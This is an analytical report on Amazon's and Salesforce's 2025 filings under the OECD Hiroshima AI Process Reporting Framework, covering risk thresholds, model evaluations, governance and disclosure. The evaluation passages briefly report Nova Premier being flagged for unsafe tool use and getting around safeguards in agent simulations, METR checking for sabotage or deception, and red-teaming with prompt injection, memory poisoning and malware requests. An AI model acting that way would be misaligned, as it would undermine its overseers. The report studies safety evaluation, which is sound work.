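# Amazon and Salesforce reports under the OECD Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

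## What the reporting framework asks and how the two companies came to file

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a G7 initiative on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2023 and is best known for its voluntary Code of Conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations explain how they follow the code. Twenty-five organisations responded in the first round, in 2025, including Amazon and Salesforce. Amazon builds AI models and sells access to them through its cloud, and Salesforce sells software that businesses use to manage their dealings with customers.

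### From the summit to the questionnaire

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023 and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), reprinted the instruction, which gave the ministers until the end of that year. By 30 October, the leaders had welcomed the finished guiding principles and Code of Conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on AI developers to apply the Code.

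The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should look for and reduce risks before release, then watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt and disclose risk policies, and protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The remaining actions cover marking AI-made content, safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

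In the first and longest action, the G7 names dangers for developers to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. One testing method it recommends is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The seventh action covers content provenance, meaning information about where content came from and whether AI made it. The G7 mentions watermarks, which are signals that an AI system embeds in its output so that software can recognise the output later. Companies answering questions on this subject often also mention Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

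The code is not binding. The G7 offered it as guidance while governments work out more lasting rules, and softened much of it with phrases such as "where technically feasible" and "as appropriate". But the G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations follow it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 gave that job to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a trial that summer and opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

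### The 39 questions

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections of very unequal length.

| Section | Questions | What the OECD wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation defines risks, tests for them, and uses outside experts and incident reports |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | What it does about the risks it finds, and how it handles data quality, copyright, privacy and the security of its models |
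| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits, test results and training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | Where AI risk sits in the organisation, how staff learn the rules, and what happens to incident records |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How people can tell that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at its output |
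| 6. Research and investment | 4 | What it spends effort on in safety research and in limiting social and environmental harm |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Which public-benefit projects and AI education it supports |

Nearly all the questions are open-ended, and organisations can answer at any length. The first begins "How does your organization define and/or classify different types of risks" and gives "unreasonable risks" as an example. The OECD does not define "unreasonable" in the questionnaire, so each company has to supply its own standard or avoid the term.

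Many of the 39 items contain several questions. One in the first section covers the metrics an organisation uses and their caveats, whether outsiders can use its channels for reporting incidents, and whether it rewards people who disclose weaknesses. The item on information security has five numbered parts, from handling model weights to detecting insider threats. A company can answer such an item with "yes", describe the part it is proudest of, and skip the rest without leaving any box empty. By contrast, the item on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks takes only a yes or no.

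The OECD's guide, *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how much information is available and how much internal coordination the answers need. Some organisations plainly spent longer. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Amazon's PDF is 23 pages long and Salesforce's is 34.

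### Who may file, and what the OECD checks

Filing is voluntary. Under the OECD's rules for the first round, an organisation qualifies if it is based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every twelve months. In return, the OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under what it calls the HAIP Brand.

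According to Bogen and colleagues, a company may also choose whether to report on particular models, its practices as a whole, or a mixture, and how much technical detail to give. Two reports with identical headings can therefore describe quite different things, as Amazon's and Salesforce's do.

Before publishing a report, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They do not assess the accuracy or quality of the answers. On its current site, the OECD says it does "not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. By listing a report, the OECD does not certify that the company complies with the Code of Conduct or endorse its practices or products.

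The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from the list. It may do so if the organisation's conduct does not match its report, if the organisation gave information it did not believe to be true, or if it goes more than a year without submitting a new report. The OECD may also ask for supporting material, which it will not publish, but its staff do not examine the substance of the answers. Evidence that a company had misdescribed itself would therefore most likely have to come from someone else, such as a customer, a journalist or a former employee.

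### What Amazon and Salesforce sell

AI policy distinguishes developers, who build AI models or systems, from deployers, who use them in a product or an organisation. Large companies tend to be both. The Code of Conduct addresses developers.

Amazon describes itself as both in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It trains the Nova family of models and rents them out through Amazon Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also uses AI across its other businesses, but it chose to write mainly about Nova. Amazon calls the Nova models frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The term has no agreed cut-off, so applying it is a judgement, and a company has an interest in applying it to its own product.

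Salesforce is further down the chain. Since 1999 it has sold customer-management software over the internet, which companies use to track sales, service requests and marketing. Its newer line, Agentforce, lets businesses set up AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling a customer's enquiry using the company's own records. Salesforce refers to both its own models and its partners' models in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), so it is also a developer. But it mostly sells model-based applications, which each customer then adapts, and its answers are about that kind of AI.

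### Two filing dates six months apart

When the questionnaire opened, the OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon and Salesforce. The others were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April 2025 and said it would accept later ones as they came.

Salesforce met the date exactly. The OECD lists its report under 15 April 2025, and Amazon's under 31 October. (The PDF copies carry slightly later dates: 22 April for Salesforce and 4 November for Amazon. Nothing turns on the difference.)

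The first 19 reports came out in April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, or at the beginning of May, according to Bogen and colleagues. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that filed them, including twelve of the thirteen companies that had pledged in February. Amazon was the exception, though it broke no rule because the OECD had set no final deadline. The delay gave Amazon the chance to read 19 other organisations' answers before publishing its own, which Salesforce, filing on the April date, could not do.

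The OECD's own study of the results does not cover Amazon, which filed about five weeks after it appeared. In September 2025 Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the 20 reports then available, and the OECD (2025) named Salesforce among the companies covered. The OECD has since written, in its introduction to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that the first round resulted in 25 reports and that the September study analysed them. Twenty-five is the right total for the year, but it includes five organisations that filed after the study, between October and December: Amazon, the Danish firm Milestone, Hitachi, the Japanese AI company ABEJA and, on 29 December, Infosys. General statements about "what the reports show" that rest on the study therefore do not include Amazon's answers.

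### Version 2.0

The OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) said that it wanted more organisations to take part, especially small and medium-sized businesses, and that it had designed the new form for the whole chain of companies between a model's maker and its final user. The first version had suited large model developers best. A consultancy or software firm that built on someone else's model had to work out which questions applied to it. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues had recommended a clearer division by role and a mixture of structured and open questions, and the new form has both.

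Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation now starts by selecting one or more of three roles. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products around models, and deployers use those products in their daily work. Each question is marked with the roles it applies to. For example, the question on sources of training data is for model developers, while the question on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system is for application developers and deployers. Amazon, by its own description, fits more than one role. Salesforce's main business fits the application developer role, which the old questionnaire did not name.

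The new form has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, and most have boxes to tick. The drop slightly overstates how much shorter the form is, since many questions have lettered follow-ups that still require a written answer. The bigger change is that the form is more specific. The old version mentioned unreasonable risks in passing. The new one has a tick box for organisations that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require safeguards once a model reaches them, and a separate question on how the organisation decides that a severe risk is unreasonable. Under provenance, organisations tick whether they use hidden signals, visible labels, detection tools or a standard such as C2PA's, and may add whether they have tested their marks against removal. Ticked answers are much easier to compare across companies than free text, but the OECD does not verify them, and it did not verify the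 written answers to the old form either.

The revised questionnaire adds questions about AI agents, which the first did not mention. Organisations that build or use agents report whether they limit what an agent may do, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor agents, or log their actions. Agents are the core of Salesforce's business, and the company contributed to the revision, as it wrote in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

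More than 50 organisations, again including Amazon and Salesforce, pledged to use the new form. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 to include in its next analysis. It lists a second report from Salesforce under 2 October 2026. By the end of November it had listed no second report from Amazon, whose first was then thirteen months old. That is past the twelve-month limit in the first-round rules, but the announcement of version 2.0 only invites organisations to update their reports each year.

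## Amazon's report on its Nova models

Amazon's report is mainly about its Nova models. Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier produce text, Canvas makes images, Reel makes video and Sonic makes speech. Amazon writes little about how it manages the risks of AI in its other businesses. For example, it doesn't discuss the AI behind its product recommendations.

Towards the end of the report, where the OECD asks about research and public benefit, Amazon describes company-wide programmes and gives much more exact details. It reports a $20 million research programme on fairness, funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation, that led to 283 publications, and a £5 million commitment to an alignment project led by the UK AI Security Institute. It also gives the power usage effectiveness of its data centres (all the energy a site uses, divided by the energy its computers use) as 1.15, against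 an industry average of 1.25. The report has no comparable figures on the safety of a Nova model, and readers have to follow its links to find them.

### How the Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Twelve of the 39 answers, ten of them in the first two sections, refer to Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Amazon endorsed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 and published the framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework covers only severe risks to the public, and Amazon handles matters such as fairness and privacy under a broader responsible AI programme. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback on the draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework as one of twelve such policies, alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

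Amazon covers three kinds of danger and sets a Critical Capability Threshold for each, meaning a level of ability that a model may not reach without added safeguards:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably make and use such a weapon.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model can enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, to find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
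- Automated AI research and development: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on weapons.

For weapons and cyber attacks, the model's help must also go materially beyond what people can get from public research or existing tools such as internet search. Evaluators call this extra help "uplift".

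Amazon begins with "maximal capability evaluations", which test the most a model can do. Testers use automated benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), red teaming by experts, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. If a model reaches a threshold, the testers tell the senior vice-president for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The developers then add safety measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights or removal of the filters. A second round of tests, the safeguards evaluation, checks whether these measures work. Senior leaders review the results and decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon promises not to release the model until it has better ones.

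The order of the two rounds matters because a test with the filters on measures both the model and the filters. Amazon cannot learn from such a test how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the filters.

The thresholds are descriptions without scores, and words such as "material", "reliably" and "appropriate" leave much to the judgement of Amazon's staff. The thresholds are also high. A model that did most but not all of an AI research team's work would not meet the research threshold.

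### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon cites its evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, as its worked example. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), all members of Amazon's responsible AI team, concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model was safe to release. Two outside organisations took part: the specialist firm Nemesys Insights in the CBRN weapons tests, and METR in the AI research tests. Amazon's internal security teams handled the cyber tests.

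On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, Premier did only slightly better than the older Nova Pro. It improved more at finding errors in laboratory procedures, answering 48% of the questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with Pro's 34%. Nemesys then gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

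Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon is much more reassuring in the OECD report, where it writes that such assessments help its models "remain within defined safety thresholds". The exercise was limited, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge, and covered only biology. They also don't describe comparing people who had the model with people who didn't, which is how Amazon's own framework defines an uplift study.

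The cyber tests included 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string. Premier showed more theoretical knowledge than Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source software. They judged that it met the safety requirements, mainly, according to Krishna and colleagues, because the model refused or the filters intervened. Filters also stopped at least one capture-the-flag attempt before the model had written a working exploit. This is decent evidence that the safeguards worked, but weak evidence about the model's maximal capability, which Amazon had promised to measure first.

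Amazon ran 100 rounds of simulations in which several copies of the model worked on a research goal in scenarios designed by an adversarial agent. Other AI models, acting as judges, flagged behaviour such as unsafe tool use or getting around safeguards in 56% of scenarios for Premier, up from 33% for Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and found none that crossed a threshold. METR saw no sign of sabotage or deception in the logs, but noted that the filters had been running here too and recommended repeating some tests with them off. It also examined Premier's work on six tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning engineering. Every solution either failed to work or fell well short of the reference solution.

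The conclusion on AI research is the best supported of the three, because an outside body read full transcripts and the model was far from the threshold. The conclusion on cyber attacks has the least independent support, because Amazon names no outside reviewer for it.

### Governance, incidents and security

Amazon reports having a central Responsible AI Governance team. Other responsible AI teams across the company write requirements for the people who build products, then assess their progress against those requirements and eight themes, including fairness, safety and transparency. Staff can take courses and custom training, though Amazon does not say which are compulsory.

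This division of labour is sensible as described, but Amazon gives outsiders little to check. It names no executive, committee or board member responsible for AI risk, does not say how often anyone meets, and gives no example of a product team that fell short and had to change course. The senior roles that sign off on a dangerous model appear only in the framework.

Amazon also has procedures for incidents, covering triage (sorting reports by urgency), escalation, validation and resolution, and its teams share what they learn about abuse. It gives no count of incidents and describes none. The OECD also asks whether companies report incidents publicly, and Amazon does not answer yes or no. It says it takes a "structured approach" that balances transparency with security, and refers the reader to a passage of the framework about sharing findings with other AI companies and government bodies.

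Amazon's least detailed answer is on information security, an item with five parts. Amazon gives a general sentence about its tested controls and refers to the framework, whose appendix supplies much of the missing detail. On insider threats, Amazon explains there that it runs background checks, monitors employees' access to sensitive material for unusual patterns, and has a security team that follows up. Engineers must belong to a restricted group and have a hardware security token to access model data. Every AI project must pass a security and safety review by a central team. The OECD also asks how often the company reviews its security measures, but in the appendix Amazon uses only words such as "regular" and "ongoing".

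### Documentation and training data

Amazon's main public documents on Nova are its AI Service Cards. Each card describes a model's intended uses, limits and design choices, and gives advice on getting good results. AWS (2024) published cards for Nova Micro, Lite, Pro, Canvas and Reel in December 2024, and Amazon has since added cards for Premier and Sonic. Amazon also publishes technical reports, user guides and service terms, and its answers on transparency mostly link to these documents.

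Amazon answers yes to the OECD's question about the sources of training data and adds one sentence referring to the service cards and technical documentation. An earlier answer on data quality gives slightly more detail, mentioning licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets and publicly available data. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* adds AI-generated data and web crawling to that list, and acknowledges that the data may contain copyrighted material and personal information. It does not name any datasets, and gives the size of the data as anywhere from thousands to trillions of data points, depending on the model or service.

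Following the links does not lead to a real answer. In its *Amazon Transparency Report*, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives Amazon 3 of the 20 points available for disclosures about Nova Premier's training data. Amazon earns one point each for disclosing how it acquires data, how it processes data, and why it generates synthetic data. It did not disclose the name of its web crawler, the amount of data or the mix of subjects. It named only one supplier of licensed data, The New York Times.

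### Customer data and copyright

According to Amazon, Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the models' responses, and AWS does not use them to train its models. However, in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an update in June 2026 under which Bedrock stores both for up to 30 days, solely to detect abuse. The update came after Amazon had filed its report and applies only to models that AWS identifies, so it does not show that the original answer was wrong. But customers relying on that answer today should check the current terms.

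The answer also covers only one way of using Nova. Stanford CRFM recorded that Amazon runs a separate website, nova.amazon.com, where it keeps people's interactions and may use them to develop its services, including AI models.

The OECD asks how companies protect intellectual property, and Amazon mostly describes how it protects its customers from copyright claims. If someone claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes their copyright, AWS will cover the customer without a cap. Its standard indemnity also covers claims about the service itself and the data used to train it. There are exceptions, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause that excludes claims arising from infringing material the customer supplied.

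The indemnity is very useful to companies choosing a model, but much less so to writers and photographers whose work is in the training data. In its answer, Amazon does not mention any way for them to keep their work out.

### Marks on AI-made content

Amazon's report is most specific about content provenance. Amazon puts an invisible watermark in every image from Canvas and every video from Reel, and a nearly imperceptible one in all speech from Sonic. It also offers tools for checking whether content came from Nova. Images from Canvas and the separate Titan Image Generator also carry Content Credentials. Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024 and is working to add Content Credentials to a video-processing service that broadcasters use. Amazon gives no figures on how well the watermarks survive editing or how often the detection tools make mistakes.

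This list does not include text. Amazon does not describe any mark for the output of Micro, Lite, Pro or Premier, although its answers on risk are mainly about such models.

In answer to a separate question about how people can know that they are dealing with an AI system, Amazon again cites watermarks and detection, which do not solve this problem. A hidden signal in a picture does not help a person typing to a chatbot, and a caller will not hear a watermark that Amazon designed to be nearly imperceptible. The business that builds the chatbot is usually best placed to tell its users, but Amazon does not explain this or state whether it requires its customers to do so.

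### Developments since the report

About a month after filing, Amazon (2025) launched four new Nova models and Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data early in a model's training. In January 2026, it published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which gives test results for one of the new models. The scores below come from that paper.

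| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Errors in laboratory procedures, short questions | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Errors in laboratory procedures, long answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
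| Capture-the-flag challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The 2025 evaluation did not include the virology test. Expert virologists average about 22% on it, even with internet access, so Premier had also beaten that average. Without guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges, up from one. Its gains were mostly on the easier challenges.

Nemesys also ran a much larger exercise, with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring of the topic, which is roughly how outside testing should work. But Krishna and colleagues publish no scores from the exercise, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was. They also conclude that the model "does not enable material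 uplift for weaponization", without explaining how a material uplift differs from the meaningful one that Nemesys found.

METR again judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold, and this time Amazon printed METR's statement in full. METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, along with information to help it rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities. Amazon again named no outside reviewer for the cyber tests. In one passage, Krishna and colleagues describe the cyber threshold as help for a "non-expert", but the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. The framework's wording is stricter, because a model needs less ability to help someone who already has some skill. Their verdict uses the framework's wording.

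Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. The January 2026 paper still cites the 2025 text, and no revised version seems to have appeared since.

On 30 November 2026, the OECD list still had no second report under Amazon's name. It did have a US entry dated 2 October 2026 with the name left blank, but this is very probably Google's rather than Amazon's. Google filed its first report on 18 April 2025, the US entry for that date is also blank, and Google's name appears nowhere on the list.

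## Salesforce's report on AI sold to businesses

Salesforce (2025) wrote mostly about products, whereas Amazon wrote mostly about models. Salesforce points out that its customers "can tailor and use AI systems in various contexts". A bank and a charity may set up the same agent for quite different work, and Salesforce cannot test every arrangement in advance. It therefore concludes that the developer should assess the harms it can reasonably foresee from the system's use.

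This is a sensible approach to adaptable software, but it leaves the OECD's question about "unreasonable risks" unanswered. Salesforce does not say how likely or severe a harm would have to be before it withheld a product. It also does not describe any test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Its partners may run such tests on the models they supply, but Salesforce does not say whether it relies on those tests.

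### The Trusted AI Review

Salesforce's main safeguard is the Trusted AI Review, an internal risk review of an AI product before launch. Product managers in its Office of Ethical and Humane Use lead the reviews. The fullest account is in Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which came out two months before the OECD filing:

1. The team building the product answers a set of questions about it. Reviewers score the answers and give priority to high-risk products.
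2. The reviewers meet the team and establish what the product does, what technology it uses and who will use it.
3. They list the ways it could cause harm and sort them into subtypes of "sociotechnical" harm, meaning harm that comes from how people and technology interact. One example is a student who loses an opportunity because an adviser trusted a faulty AI summary.
4. They assess each risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them.
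5. They work out safeguards with the product team. If these need more testing, a separate team checks that they work.
6. They file ethical problems as bugs in the system that Salesforce's engineers use for other software faults. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can delay or block a launch.

The last step matters most, because it gives the reviewers some power over the product's schedule.

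Salesforce gives the example of an agent that emails leads (potential customers) in bulk, answers common questions, books calls and passes harder questions to a human salesperson. The reviewers confirmed that if a lead swore at the agent, it stayed polite and took the lead off the mailing list. If someone asks about a sensitive subject, such as religious dress, the agent looks for an answer in approved material and hands over to a person if it is unsure. Security staff checked that the agent would not reveal one lead's data to another. They also tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into a message to take control of the model.

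The reviewers did not fully solve the problem of oversight. The agent could send emails that no manager had read, so by default the system holds them in batches for a time so managers can review them. But the system stores each email in the record of the lead who received it, which makes it hard for a manager to see what the agent is telling leads overall. Salesforce acknowledged this and wrote that it was developing dashboards to help.

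Salesforce deserves credit for publishing a case with an unresolved issue, but it left out the ratings before and after safeguards, which are the main product of step four. It also didn't say how severe the reviewers thought the oversight problem was or whether that problem delayed the launch. Holding emails back only helps if a manager reads them, and managers are less likely to read them as the number grows.

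### What customers may not do

Salesforce also restricts its customers by contract. Under its AI acceptable use policy, which it introduced in 2023 and updated for agents in 2024, they may not use its generative AI for:

- automated decisions with legal effects
- individual advice of the kind that licensed professionals give
- explicit predictions of someone's protected characteristics, such as race or religion
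- coordinated fake activity to manipulate public debate or political campaigns
- child sexual exploitation
- weapons development
- adult content and dating apps.

Salesforce adds that the tools are "not intended" for uses that could cause death, serious injury or catastrophic damage, including warfare and the operation of critical infrastructure. These are the gravest harms in the answer, but the wording is weaker than for the list above.

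A contract can prohibit far more uses than a company could test for, but it works only if someone notices a breach. Salesforce does not explain how it looks for breaches. It says its staff track reported incidents, check them against the general acceptable use policy and keep a log, so enforcement seems to depend heavily on complaints. The customer controls the most useful evidence, a full record of prompts and responses. Salesforce does not say how many breaches it has found or how many customers it has suspended.

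### Tests and their results

Salesforce first scores its models on measures such as bias, privacy and robustness. If a model scores poorly on one, testers attack that weakness to see how the model behaves. Some of this testing is manual, including hackathons and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Salesforce also uses "fuzzing", in which software generates random variations on attacks that have already worked, sends them to the model and marks each response pass or fail.

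Salesforce has a separate set of security tests for its agents, called ExploitAI. Testers try to change an agent's goals, plant false information in its memory or sources, exhaust its computing resources and exploit the connections between several agents. Salesforce has also asked employees around the world to invent personas and talk to the AI in those roles, to bring out subtler forms of bias. The report gives no results for either programme.

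The results that it does give are hard to interpret:

| Salesforce's figure | What is missing |
|---|---|
| 19 internal and 2 external red-teaming exercises as of September 2024 | The products tested, the length of each exercise and the number of problems found |
| 35% fewer toxic, biased or unsafe outputs in an AI marketing feature | The starting rate, the number of outputs and the definition of each fault |
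| A fall in biased outputs from 69% to 4% in work with a partner company | The number of outputs, the definition of bias and whether the final test used new prompts |
| More than $23 million invested in the bug bounty programme | The share that went to AI products |

A 35% cut could mean a fall from 60% of outputs to 39%, which would still be alarming, or from 2% to 1.3%. The partner's result includes the rates before and after, and the fall from 69% to 4% is a great improvement. But if the engineers tuned the system on the same prompts they used to measure it, the rate could be much higher on new prompts.

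Salesforce is more careful when it discusses benchmarks. It warns that a toxicity score does not show how often a model will produce toxic content or how bad that content will be. It adds that a model may do especially well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. Salesforce should have given similar caveats for its own percentages.

Salesforce also contradicts itself about where it tests. When asked about secure environments, it says that all its testing is "within Salesforce" and takes place before launch. Elsewhere in the report, it says that it outsourced the testing of two Einstein for Developers products, which help programmers write code, and of PixelPlayground, a research model. It also recommends bug bounties for catching new harms after launch. Perhaps it meant outside testers worked on systems it controlled, but it does not say so. In the impact report,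 Salesforce says the outside experts tried to make the products generate biased or toxic code, but it does not report what they found.

### The Einstein Trust Layer

The Einstein Trust Layer is Salesforce software that sits between a customer's data and a language model. When an employee asks for a draft reply to a complaint, for example, the software finds relevant records the employee has permission to see and adds them to the prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model, scans the answer for toxic content and logs the exchange in an audit trail.

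Salesforce calls the step of adding records "grounding" and tells the OECD that it "prevents AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In a case study in the impact report, Salesforce claims only that grounding reduces them, which is more believable because a model can still misread a correct record.

Salesforce also promises "zero retention", which means that no customer data is stored outside Salesforce and that the model keeps neither the prompt nor the output. The promise covers models that Salesforce hosts and outside models within what it calls its Shared Trust Boundary. The audit trail still keeps a copy of the conversation for the customer. Some features let customers connect their own models, and Salesforce does not say whether the promise covers those.

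The Trust Layer can mask data, hiding personal and payment-card details before a prompt goes to another company's model. In a footnote to its impact report, Salesforce says that it has disabled masking for agents. It does not mention masking in its OECD filing, but still writes there that the Trust Layer "protects sensitive data from exposure to an external LLM" (a large language model). A reader could easily assume that this protection works the same way for Agentforce, the company's main AI product. Agents still have the access controls and the retention promise, but an outside model may receive a customer's name or card number unmasked.

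### Oversight and security reviews

On governance, Salesforce gives much more detail than Amazon. It lists these bodies and how often they meet:

| Body | Members and role | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee of the board | Directors, who hear from the Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer and give feedback | Quarterly, with that officer |
| AI Trust Council | Executives from security, engineering, research, legal and other departments, who coordinate decisions on AI products | Bi-weekly |
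| Ethical Use Advisory Council | Outside experts, executives and other employees, who advise the Office of Ethical and Humane Use | Quarterly |
| Human Rights Steering Committee | Executives who oversee the company's human rights programme | Quarterly |

The Office of Ethical and Humane Use also takes policy and product questions to the company's top executives for approval. The structure is credible, with a senior officer in charge and a route to the board. But Salesforce does not explain whose view prevails in a disagreement. It set up the AI Trust Council partly to speed up decisions, and the council that includes outside members has only an advisory role. Salesforce does not name those members or give an example of advice it followed or rejected.

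Salesforce's clearest example of restraint came in 2017, before the advisory council existed. After considering facial recognition's problems with accuracy, bias and privacy, the company chose not to develop the technology.

Salesforce also gives specific intervals for its security reviews, whereas Amazon's answer to the same question uses words such as "regular". Salesforce reviews its security policies and controls every year, holds management meetings on information security twice a year, and checks access to live systems, including AI services, every quarter. It reviews privileged accounts (those with unusually wide access) every month, and the division of duties between staff every 30 days. Outside auditors examine its security controls at least once a year. Most of this is ordinary practice for a large software company and not particular to AI, but a customer or auditor could check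 it.

All Salesforce employees take security training every year. For responsible AI, Salesforce says only that it distributes training sessions and material to relevant staff through Slack, its workplace messaging service. It does not say that anyone has to complete them.

Salesforce is also vague about incidents. When asked whether it reports them publicly, it refers to its security advisories, training courses and service status websites. Customers could learn from the status websites that an agent was offline, but the answer does not mention where they could learn that an agent had given dangerous or discriminatory replies.

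### What Salesforce publishes

The OECD asks companies which kinds of information they make public. The options include the results of risk evaluations, assessments of effects on society, red-teaming results, and a system's abilities and limits. Salesforce names only one option, "other technical documentation and instructions for use if relevant".

Salesforce publishes more than this suggests. Its impact report contains assessments of two products, and the company links to articles about its red teaming. It also has model cards, which are short public documents on a model's uses and risks. These cover only several of its predictive models, which estimate things such as the chance of a sale and do not generate text. Salesforce mentions no model cards for the generative models behind its agents.

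Salesforce has also built a public benchmark of language models for business software. It scores the models on sales and customer-service tasks for accuracy, cost, speed, and trust and safety. The data comes from the real operations of Salesforce and its customers, and both employees and customers judge the answers. The benchmark should help a business choose a model, but it is less useful for judging a finished agent, whose behaviour also depends on its instructions, the records it can access and the actions it is allowed to take.

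The audit trail is much more detailed. It lets a customer's administrators see what an agent did and which data influenced it, but it is not available to the public, including the people talking to the agent.

Salesforce says that its researchers train models on open-source datasets that the company has vetted, and that it does not scrape the web. They may also use anonymised, combined customer data if the customers concerned explicitly agree. This is clearer than Amazon's statement, but many open datasets consist of text that someone else scraped, so it doesn't establish whether the models learned from copyrighted work. Salesforce names no datasets in the answer and describes only its own models. In its two-sentence answer on intellectual property, it says that it uses "legally compliant datasets" and that its policies require customers to respect other people's rights.

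### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Salesforce deals mainly with disclosure, while Amazon focuses on marking files. Salesforce requires every AI feature to carry a disclaimer or notice about AI-generated content and its risks. Customers must also tell people when they are interacting with AI, including Agentforce agents, and may not pass off AI-made content as human work. The sales agent in the impact report identifies itself as an AI in all its messages.

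These rules suit Salesforce's products well, since they put the duty on the business that runs the chatbot. Enforcement is again the weakness, because Salesforce does not say how it checks that customers comply.

It is also easy to copy the text of an email without the disclaimer, and then nothing in the copy shows that AI wrote it. The customer's administrators can check the audit trail, but the recipient can't.

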